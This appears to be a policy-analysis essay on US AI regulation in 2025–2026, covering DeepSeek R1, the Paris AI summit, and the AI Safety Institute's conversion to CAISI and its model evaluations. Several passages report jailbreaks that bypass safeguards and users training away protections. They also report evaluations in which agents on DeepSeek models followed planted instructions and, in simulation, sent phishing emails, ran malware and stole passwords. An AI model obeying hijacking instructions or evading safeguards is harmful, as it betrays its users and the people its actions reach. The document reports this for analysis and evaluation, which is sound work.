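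China was close behind the United States in January 2025, though how close depends on the comparison. Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Amodei compared V3 with American models that were seven to ten months older. He also thought R1 made the gap look smaller than it would soon be. Training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought large gains, so several companies could do it well. Once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions, he expected companies with fewer chips to fall behind. Estimates of the lead have changed since, but DeepSeek was already a serious competitor in January.

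The claim that American rules had slowed American companies is much harder to support. No federal rule required approval before a model's release, and the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order did not delay any releases. OpenAI previewed o1 while that order was in force, and DeepSeek was catching up to OpenAI with R1.

The computing threshold further weakens Sacks's example. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that training V3 took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. The later work on R1 added only about 5% to V3's chip hours. Biden's order required reports on models above 10^26 operations, about 34 times V3's total. An American company that trained the same model would have been far below the threshold, so the duty to report did not keep American companies from producing V3 first.

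Sacks was also wrong to assume that China had no comparable rules. Meyer pointed out at the time that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. China was therefore catching up while having more rules than the United States, though this doesn't prove that regulation is harmless, since DeepSeek might have moved even faster without it.

Cruz's argument about audits and certifications is better, because it concerns rules that might come later. But R1 is no evidence that such rules would be slow, and none of these statements included an estimate of how long a review would take.

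The premise about lost time has a serious argument behind it. Amodei suggested that AI systems may eventually help build better AI systems, so a temporary lead could become a lasting one. If he is right, a delay of a few months at the wrong moment could matter enormously. R1 is evidence against this, since DeepSeek had come from behind and nearly caught up. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors were selling because they thought a "fast follower" could capture many of the gains. If following is that easy, an American company that lost a few months could also catch up.

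If Sacks's estimate was right and Congress had adopted the 90-day review in the Romney bill, the review would have been as long as a three-month lead and half as long as a six-month one. But a company can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one, so the review would delay sales and public use, and perhaps what the company learned from its users, more than it would delay research. It would set the company back more if the government also had to authorise the training, as *Certified Safe* proposed.

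R1 supported the first premise, did not support the second, and gave evidence both for and against the third. It was a good reason to ask how long an approval process would take, but a poor reason to repeal a reporting duty.

### Tighter chip controls and American open models

Others drew quite different policy conclusions from DeepSeek-R1. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote on January 30 that DeepSeek had called the administration's hands-off approach into question, and that both lawmakers and companies wanted tighter export controls and clearer federal standards. NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found that members of both parties were alarmed about China but could not agree on a response.

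Amodei wanted to keep the American lead by denying China chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China also got them, it might direct more of its talent and money to military uses and take the lead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

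R1 seemed to count against export controls, since DeepSeek had succeeded despite them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may even have sped China up by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had never been very short of chips. By one report it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, perhaps a third to a half of what a major American company had. Some were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and others were H20s, which were still legal but which Amodei wanted to ban. He wrote that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands.

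Two other pieces of evidence support his reading. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and might take another year or two to have their full effect. R1 therefore came too early to be a fair test of them. But both points are compatible with the view in Brookings that a shortage of chips encourages better engineering.

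Amodei's essay does not discuss pre-approval, but his argument bears on it because a government can protect a lead by slowing its rival as well as by sparing its own companies from rules. If chip controls added six months to the American lead, the United States could more easily accept the delay of a 90-day review. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing with Blumenthal in 2023, also sought restrictions in response to DeepSeek, introducing a bill on January 29 to cut AI ties with China (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025).

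Trump's chip policy fits badly with the idea that speed mattered most. In the Miami speech he proposed a tax of up to 100% on foreign chips, most of which came from Taiwan. Trager told Meyer that this would make American data centres much more expensive. Trump may have thought the threat would quickly bring factories to the US, but it was a strange risk if he believed a few months would decide the race.

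Others concluded that America needed better open-weight models. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, told Bloomberg Government that DeepSeek's openness was good news because American companies could build on its technology, if the technology was real. By April 2026 Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, was treating that openness as a threat. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), he complains that Biden's officials favoured closed models while Chinese developers won over the world's open-source users, and warns that Chinese values would spread with Chinese weights.

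This is an argument against pre-approval of open-weight models. If the US government held back American ones, developers could download Chinese ones instead, and the government would lose influence without making the capability less available. It is a weaker objection to reviewing closed models such as o1, whose developers keep control of them after release.

### The safety of a model anyone can download

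R1 also gave supporters of safety rules a reason for urgency. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, can make R1 produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives. They add that its reasoning ability makes such plans more practical to carry out. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. They rated its safety as superior when an extra system screened conversations.

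The screening system runs on DeepSeek's own service, so people who download the weights can leave it out. Guo and colleagues warn that these users can also train away the model's built-in protections. On February 5, Amodei discussed with Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, how readily DeepSeek gives information about biological weapons. Later that year CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, found DeepSeek's models easier to misuse than American ones.

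These weaknesses help the case for examining powerful models before release, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. But they also show that an American approval rule might achieve little. DeepSeek did not need Washington's permission to put R1 online. A federal agency could have forbidden American companies to host it, but would have struggled to stop individuals from downloading a copy. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations, as the Romney bill proposed, would not have covered R1. A lower threshold would have covered it, along with many more American developers. NTIA's warning that restrictions on weights depend on other countries adopting similar ones had looked somewhat theoretical in 2024, but R1 provided a concrete example.

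R1 also gave some useful evidence to people who doubted that testing could show whether a model was safe. DeepSeek tested the model in two configurations and got two different ratings, and neither covers how R1 will behave after someone else retrains it. A regulator could approve the version it had tested and still know little about the versions people would use. The American politicians who cited R1 against regulation talked about speed and China instead of making this point.

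Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, was sceptical of calls from Andreessen and others to support American AI companies and weaken regulation because of DeepSeek, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025). Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so it stood to gain from lighter rules whatever China did. This interest doesn't make him wrong, but he had held the same view before R1 existed.

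### Which decisions the shock could have influenced

R1 came out too late to cause the revocation, so it could have affected only how officials defended it. A week after R1's release, Trump was still defending the revocation by talking about "woke" AI, and Sacks was the one who linked it to China.

R1 very probably made little difference to Executive Order 14179, which made AI dominance official policy. Trump signed the order on January 23, three days after R1's release and four days before the market fell. By his own account, he began reading about DeepSeek only around the weekend after he signed. His advisers may have known more, because V3 had been public since December. But Trump's allies had been drafting a replacement order in the summer of 2024, and the final text doesn't mention China.

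The administration had already chosen deregulation by the last week of January, when R1 could first have influenced its decisions. R1 could have affected later actions, including Vance's speech in Paris, the renaming of the AI Safety Institute in June and the action plan in July, for which several companies cited DeepSeek in their submissions. It may also have made deregulation easier to defend and harder to reverse, especially in Congress, where FGS Global (2025) found leaders of both parties using DeepSeek to stress the need for American leadership.

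Trump seems to have been less frightened than his advisers. According to the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek, do you believe it is a national security threat?* (2025), when a reporter asked him whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he answered "No" and called it a very good development. He had wanted fewer rules for AI before he heard of DeepSeek, and he still wanted fewer afterward.

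## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain started to discuss the dangers of AI. It opened two weeks after DeepSeek's success shook the stock market. Vance explained the Trump administration's AI policy there in his first foreign address as vice president, and the United States and Britain then refused to sign the final declaration.

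### From safety to action

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* notes that the British capped it at 100 people from 30 countries. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, where leading AI companies voluntarily promised to write plans for managing the worst risks of their models.

France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and dropped "safety" from the summit's title. It put investment, jobs, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries on the agenda. A working group of 29 states, seven technology companies and various other organisations had spent seven months preparing for the summit. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that its task was to find points of consensus and map what AI governance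 needed, with safety frameworks as one item among several.

The biggest announcements were about money. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France and told investors that this matched recent American plans, relative to the country's size. The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion programme for the European Union. Private companies and investors pledged three quarters of that. The rest came from the Commission and included a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025).

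The International AI Safety Report got much less attention. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published it a week before the Paris summit. They warned that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or escape human control. Bengio discussed the findings at many side events, but the leaders did not mention the report in their declaration. CSIS found that many companies had kept their Seoul promises, yet none presented its safety plan at the summit, where they showed new products instead.

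### Vance's speech

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. At the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". He did not discuss testing models, or any danger from them other than their use by hostile governments.

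He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, but gave no example of an AI rule that had done any harm. He criticised two EU laws by name. He thought the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, made companies police opinions, and he objected to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because small firms faced endless compliance costs and some had blocked European users. He never named the EU's AI Act, but he warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

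Vance was also suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The question is a fair one to ask about Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, even though it exempted small companies. But a rule can protect a large company from competitors and still make its products safer.

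Vance then accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He compared their AI to cheap, subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment, and told the other governments that a partnership with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China or DeepSeek, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took him to be referring to Beijing.

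Part of Vance's speech was about competitiveness. He promised to keep the American lead, and said that the most powerful systems would be built in the US with American chips and that overregulation would deter people from taking risks. He expected the US to attract more than half of the roughly $700 billion projected to be spent on AI in 2028, and credited the country's open regulatory environment. The rest of the speech was about censorship, ideological bias, incumbents and American workers, and those complaints did not depend on China having an AI industry.

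Vance's claims about competitiveness mostly contrasted an open America with a heavily regulated Europe and had little to do with China. When he discussed authoritarian rivals, he proposed guarding chips and AI from theft, working with allies to cut off the rivals' access to them, and not buying the rivals' products. He did not argue that a safety rule would let China overtake the United States. He came closest in a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he called dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones. He said that if "we" held ourselves back on AI, more than GDP would suffer. He was a guest and his audience included Chinese officials, so he may have left the connection to China unstated for diplomatic reasons.

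The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without asking first. Anyone who holds that principle will oppose pre-approval whether or not China is close behind, and however good the safety tests are. Vance did not question whether safety tests work.

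### The declaration and the two refusals

The leaders' declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- sustainability
- international cooperation

The signatories launched a platform for AI projects in the public interest. They also welcomed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work and an observatory to study its energy use. On safety, they commended the earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They did not ask any government to test models, set danger thresholds or refuse a release.

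Fifty-eight countries, including China, initially signed the summit statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. Signing required little of China because the text contained no specific binding commitments.

According to the Law Gazette, the United States declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign the summit's declaration. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, in The Independent, also describes reported American concern over the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". If these reports are right, the refusal had more to do with the administration's opposition to "woke" policy than with safety rules or China.

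Britain complained that the declaration was too weak. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this explanation in a July letter and added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

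Not everybody believed the British government's reasons for refusing to sign the summit statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a technology policy research group, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Trump. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, so it evidently did not share the American objection to environmental language.

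### Europe's promise to simplify

The evening before Vance spoke, Macron had promised that "we will simplify". He complained that Europe was usually too slow and proposed copying the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline, streamlined procedures and one person in charge. He wanted to use this approach for data centres, authorisations and bringing AI to market. That would make approvals faster without abolishing them.

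von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and argued that safety was in the interest of business. She also promised to "cut red tape". Macron balanced his message in much the same way on the second day, when he said that AI needed rules in order to move forward.

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concludes that competition had replaced safety as European leaders' main concern. GZERO Media traces France's turn towards business to late 2023, so Vance and DeepSeek cannot have started the shift. Trump's deregulation added to the pressure, according to China Daily's *France, EU promise to cut red tape on AI* (2025). European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States as well as China, and each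 government that loosened its rules gave the others a reason to do the same.

The AI Act was the strictest AI law of any Western government at the Paris summit, but it did not require pre-approval of frontier models. DFRLab notes that it requires companies to carry out lengthy risk assessments and audits before releasing advanced models. Developers of general-purpose models do this work themselves, however, and no European regulator has to authorise the release.

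### Britain renames its institute

On February 14, three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counted as bias. They would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department would deal with bias.

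Little changed in substance. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. The main addition was a team studying criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. Kyle may have had Washington in mind when he made his disclaimer about free speech and bias, since it came soon after Vance's complaints, but there is no direct evidence of this.

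Kyle also said in Munich that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access." He wanted the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and to share the results with allies rather than the public.

In the same speech, Kyle reported that existing safeguards were insufficient and that attackers could get around them in every model the institute had tested. This bears on the assurance doubt because the tests showed that safeguards failed, which is easier than showing that a model is safe. If Britain had made release depend on safeguards that nobody could evade, it would have had to refuse all of those models. Kyle treated the results as a reason for more research and closer work with the companies.

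### The "missed opportunity" and the organisers' reply

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He expected extremely capable AI within a few years and thought governments were moving too slowly. He wanted them to keep democracies in the lead, take security risks more seriously and prepare for economic disruption. On the Hard Fork podcast, he predicted that some of the people at the conference "are going to look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

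Amodei feared losing the race to authoritarian countries but still asked for regulation. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities, but he did not ask for licences.

Many of the groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were disappointed too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found the declaration so vague that it urged countries not to sign. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also called the summit a missed opportunity in *The Paris AI Summit*, but they welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats.

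Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in March that the summit had been an immense success (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). She argued that a technology with such wide effects should not be left to a few large companies, and said France had therefore invited countries that do not build leading models. She pointed to Current AI, a new foundation with an initial €400 million for open and socially useful AI projects, and described the summit as a first step towards winning Britain over.

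Her defence is convincing on who should have a say, because Bletchley had left out most of the world. It does not answer Amodei's complaint, because a larger meeting could still have discussed the Safety Report in its main sessions. Von der Leyen came closer to answering it when she said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was time to act, but most of the action she then described was investment.

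### What Paris changed for pre-approval

No government proposed international pre-approval in Paris, so the summit did not rule it out. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments already had the declaration's text on February 7, four days before Vance spoke, so his speech cannot have removed such a proposal from it. American negotiators may have weakened earlier drafts, but the objections reported in the press were about inclusivity and the environment. China, whose own rules require developers to register many public chatbots before launch, signed the declaration, which contained no similar requirement.

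The summit probably made an international system of approval harder to build. The Bletchley series was one of the few places where governments might have negotiated the global standards that Altman had called for in 2023. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. Vance's threat also made it riskier for any country to hold back an American model on its own. None of this limited what Congress or the president could do at home, where the administration was already writing the action plan that Trump had ordered in January.

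## The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier. The US institute had been testing frontier models before their release since autumn 2024, and any approval system would need people who could do such testing.

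### An institute without powers

The Biden administration announced the institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute had no regulatory power.

The AI Safety Institute relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

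That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff ran a practice set of tasks, fixed problems that might be holding the model back, and then ran the full set. In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. It proposed a command, a program ran it on a sealed-off virtual computer and returned the result, and this continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

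US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model (35%). Claude did much worse than human experts on most questions about biology research, but sometimes beat them when it could use specialised software. Publicly available jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases.

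US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release in December. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 scored 45% on the American hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and 36% on the British ones at "apprentice" level, against 46%. A score of 45% on 40 pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so neither gap is strong evidence by itself. A regulator would have struggled to judge o1's hacking ability from these two sets of results.

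The testers warned readers not to treat the Claude results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had covered only a few kinds of risk in limited time, and they expected users to find better ways to use the model and to evade its safeguards. The government's own testers had thus raised a version of the assurance doubt while Biden was president. They responded by planning longer tests after release.

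### Cuts and changes of wording

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its staff were not invited to the Paris summit, Axios (2025) reported. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, which would gut the institute because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation.

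*AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that NIST could lose up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff. The institute's defenders also used the race with China to argue for keeping its testers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the planned cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, said that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

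The actual cuts were much smaller. According to Axios (2025), NIST fired 73 probationary employees on March 3. None were technical staff, and 42 worked on subsidies for chip factories.

That month NIST also introduced a new agreement for outside researchers working with the institute, according to the trade magazine B&T's summary of a report in Wired. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to reduce "ideological biases". Earlier versions had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The change follows Trump and Vance's complaints about "woke" AI and has little to do with testing for weapons or cyberattacks.

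Some members of Congress wanted a different name before Lutnick did. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said in February that he would reintroduce a bill to call the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Evidently, some politicians who disliked the word "safety" still wanted the institute to exist.

### What Lutnick announced

Lutnick justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no examples, and the institute had never had the power to censor or regulate. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards", so he can't have objected to standards in general.

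The department listed six sets of tasks for CAISI, and the word "safety" does not appear in any of them. They also omit the labelling of AI-generated content, which Kelly had described as a focus in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" was probably meant to steer it away from more speculative dangers, such as humans losing control of an AI system. The 2024 tests had also measured how well models could help to develop other AI, which is relevant to that danger. The list of risks does not include this ability, although "such as" would let CAISI keep testing for it.

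CAISI kept most of the institute's testing work. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models, help write voluntary standards, and work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It also stayed inside NIST, as the agency's acting director confirmed a week later (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*).

CAISI's new tasks concerned foreign countries. It would compare American AI systems with those of "adversaries", look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the adversaries' systems, and track how widely people were adopting foreign AI. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI therefore had to look for dangers in American companies' models and also defend those companies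 abroad. These two jobs could conflict, for example if a foreign government wanted to restrict an American model because of CAISI's own findings.

### The first evaluation of DeepSeek

In July, the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI published its first results on September 30. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

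The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was small for knowledge but large for hacking. In scores that CAISI reprinted that December, V3.1 got 89.0% on a broad test of knowledge and Opus 4 got 90.2%. On a test of exploiting software flaws, V3.1 got 36.7% and Opus 4 got 66.7%. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

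The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested models as agents by planting instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the planted instructions 12 times as often as those running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

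Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI was more careful. In warnings quoted by MeriTalk, it said that the results were preliminary, that its measurements had known "methodological limitations", and that including particular models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) predicted that the findings would help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

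Lutnick's summary is hard to reconcile with the warnings about DeepSeek that January. If DeepSeek was far behind, the United States had more time for a short review before release. But the only lesson he drew was that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford complained that outsiders could not check the private benchmarks and that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which might be just as easy to jailbreak. CAISI had found no backdoor, Hartford added, and people who run the weights on their own machines send no data to China.

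Hartford makes models without safeguards and so has a stake in the matter, but the complaint about comparisons is partly right. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight, so the evaluation can't show how much of DeepSeek's weakness was typical of open models. The complaint about private benchmarks is weaker. If a developer can see the test questions, the model may have trained on them. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but it also makes the results harder to check. Hartford's remark about backdoors is fair, though failing to find one is poor evidence that none exists.

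### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI evaluated Chinese models regularly after that.

| Model and developer | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; in hacking, similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
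| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Tested only on hacking; better than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

CAISI (2026) based its estimate of eight months on a method used to score school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared V4 Pro with earlier American models. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any particular task.

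V4 Pro appeared only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. The two sets of results differed most on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one in which models translate software from one programming language to another. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, the opposite of its 2025 result on cost. It probably would not have publicized this if it had only wanted to discredit Chinese AI.

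The results on safeguards were mixed too. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but the model never refused when CAISI asked it to develop software exploits as an agent. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and cautions that Z.ai's service might behave differently.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 and published the results on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. CAISI also gave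 it 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. A licensing body would want roughly this information before the weights came out, but Moonshot, like DeepSeek, did not need American permission.

### The agreements of spring 2026

On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. According to MeriTalk, those agreements were with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the models or the results.

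Developers often gave CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that it could measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part. These tests went further than those in 2024, though a company could still decline. The next month, Executive Order 14409 brought the National Security Agency into the review of models.

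*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the announcement a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. The announcement came about a month after Anthropic said that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in widely used software, so the timing may well reflect new alarm. But "reversal" is too strong a word for the agreements themselves, since Lutnick had told CAISI to sign such agreements eleven months earlier and the first two dated from 2024. The commentary also objects that compulsory testing would put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones, though it does not estimate how long the tests would take.

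### Whether safety work ended

Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign that priorities had really changed, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Alternatively, Lutnick may have kept the tests under a name that Republicans could support. MeriTalk took him to mean that CAISI would emphasise innovation without abandoning safety concerns.

Carvao is right about the stated mission. The officials dropped the work on bias and AI-generated content, gave CAISI no explicit task on loss of control, and made it a promoter of the industry it tests. But the testing continued, so anyone who predicted its end was wrong. A year later CAISI had agreements with five leading developers instead of two, and was testing models with their safeguards removed. There is less evidence that Lutnick deliberately protected the testers. At his confirmation hearing he had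 called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and praised its AI scientists, so he probably wanted to keep them, but neither he nor his department said that the new name was meant to protect them.

An approval system would need much of what CAISI kept from the institute, including experienced testers, companies used to handing over unreleased models, and contacts in the security agencies. It would also need a definition of "safe enough", which Buhl and colleagues treat as a basic part of a safety case. The institute never had such a definition, and Lutnick did not ask CAISI to write one. CAISI's published work mostly measures models' capabilities and compares them, so it would mainly help support the argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing serious harm.

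Lutnick did not say that the tests were unreliable, and he gave the testers more to do, so doubts about the tests' reliability do not explain his decision. The competitiveness argument explains it better, because the government could use voluntary tests to learn what American and Chinese models could do without gaining any power to delay an American release. But Lutnick gave censorship as his first reason, as Trump had in Cedar Rapids.

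## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the company submissions behind it

On February 6, 2025, two weeks after Trump ordered an AI action plan in Executive Order 14179, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) said that Biden's order had hampered innovation with "burdensome government requirements", so respondents could guess that the administration would welcome calls for less regulation. But it also invited comments on risks, safety standards and the "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs".

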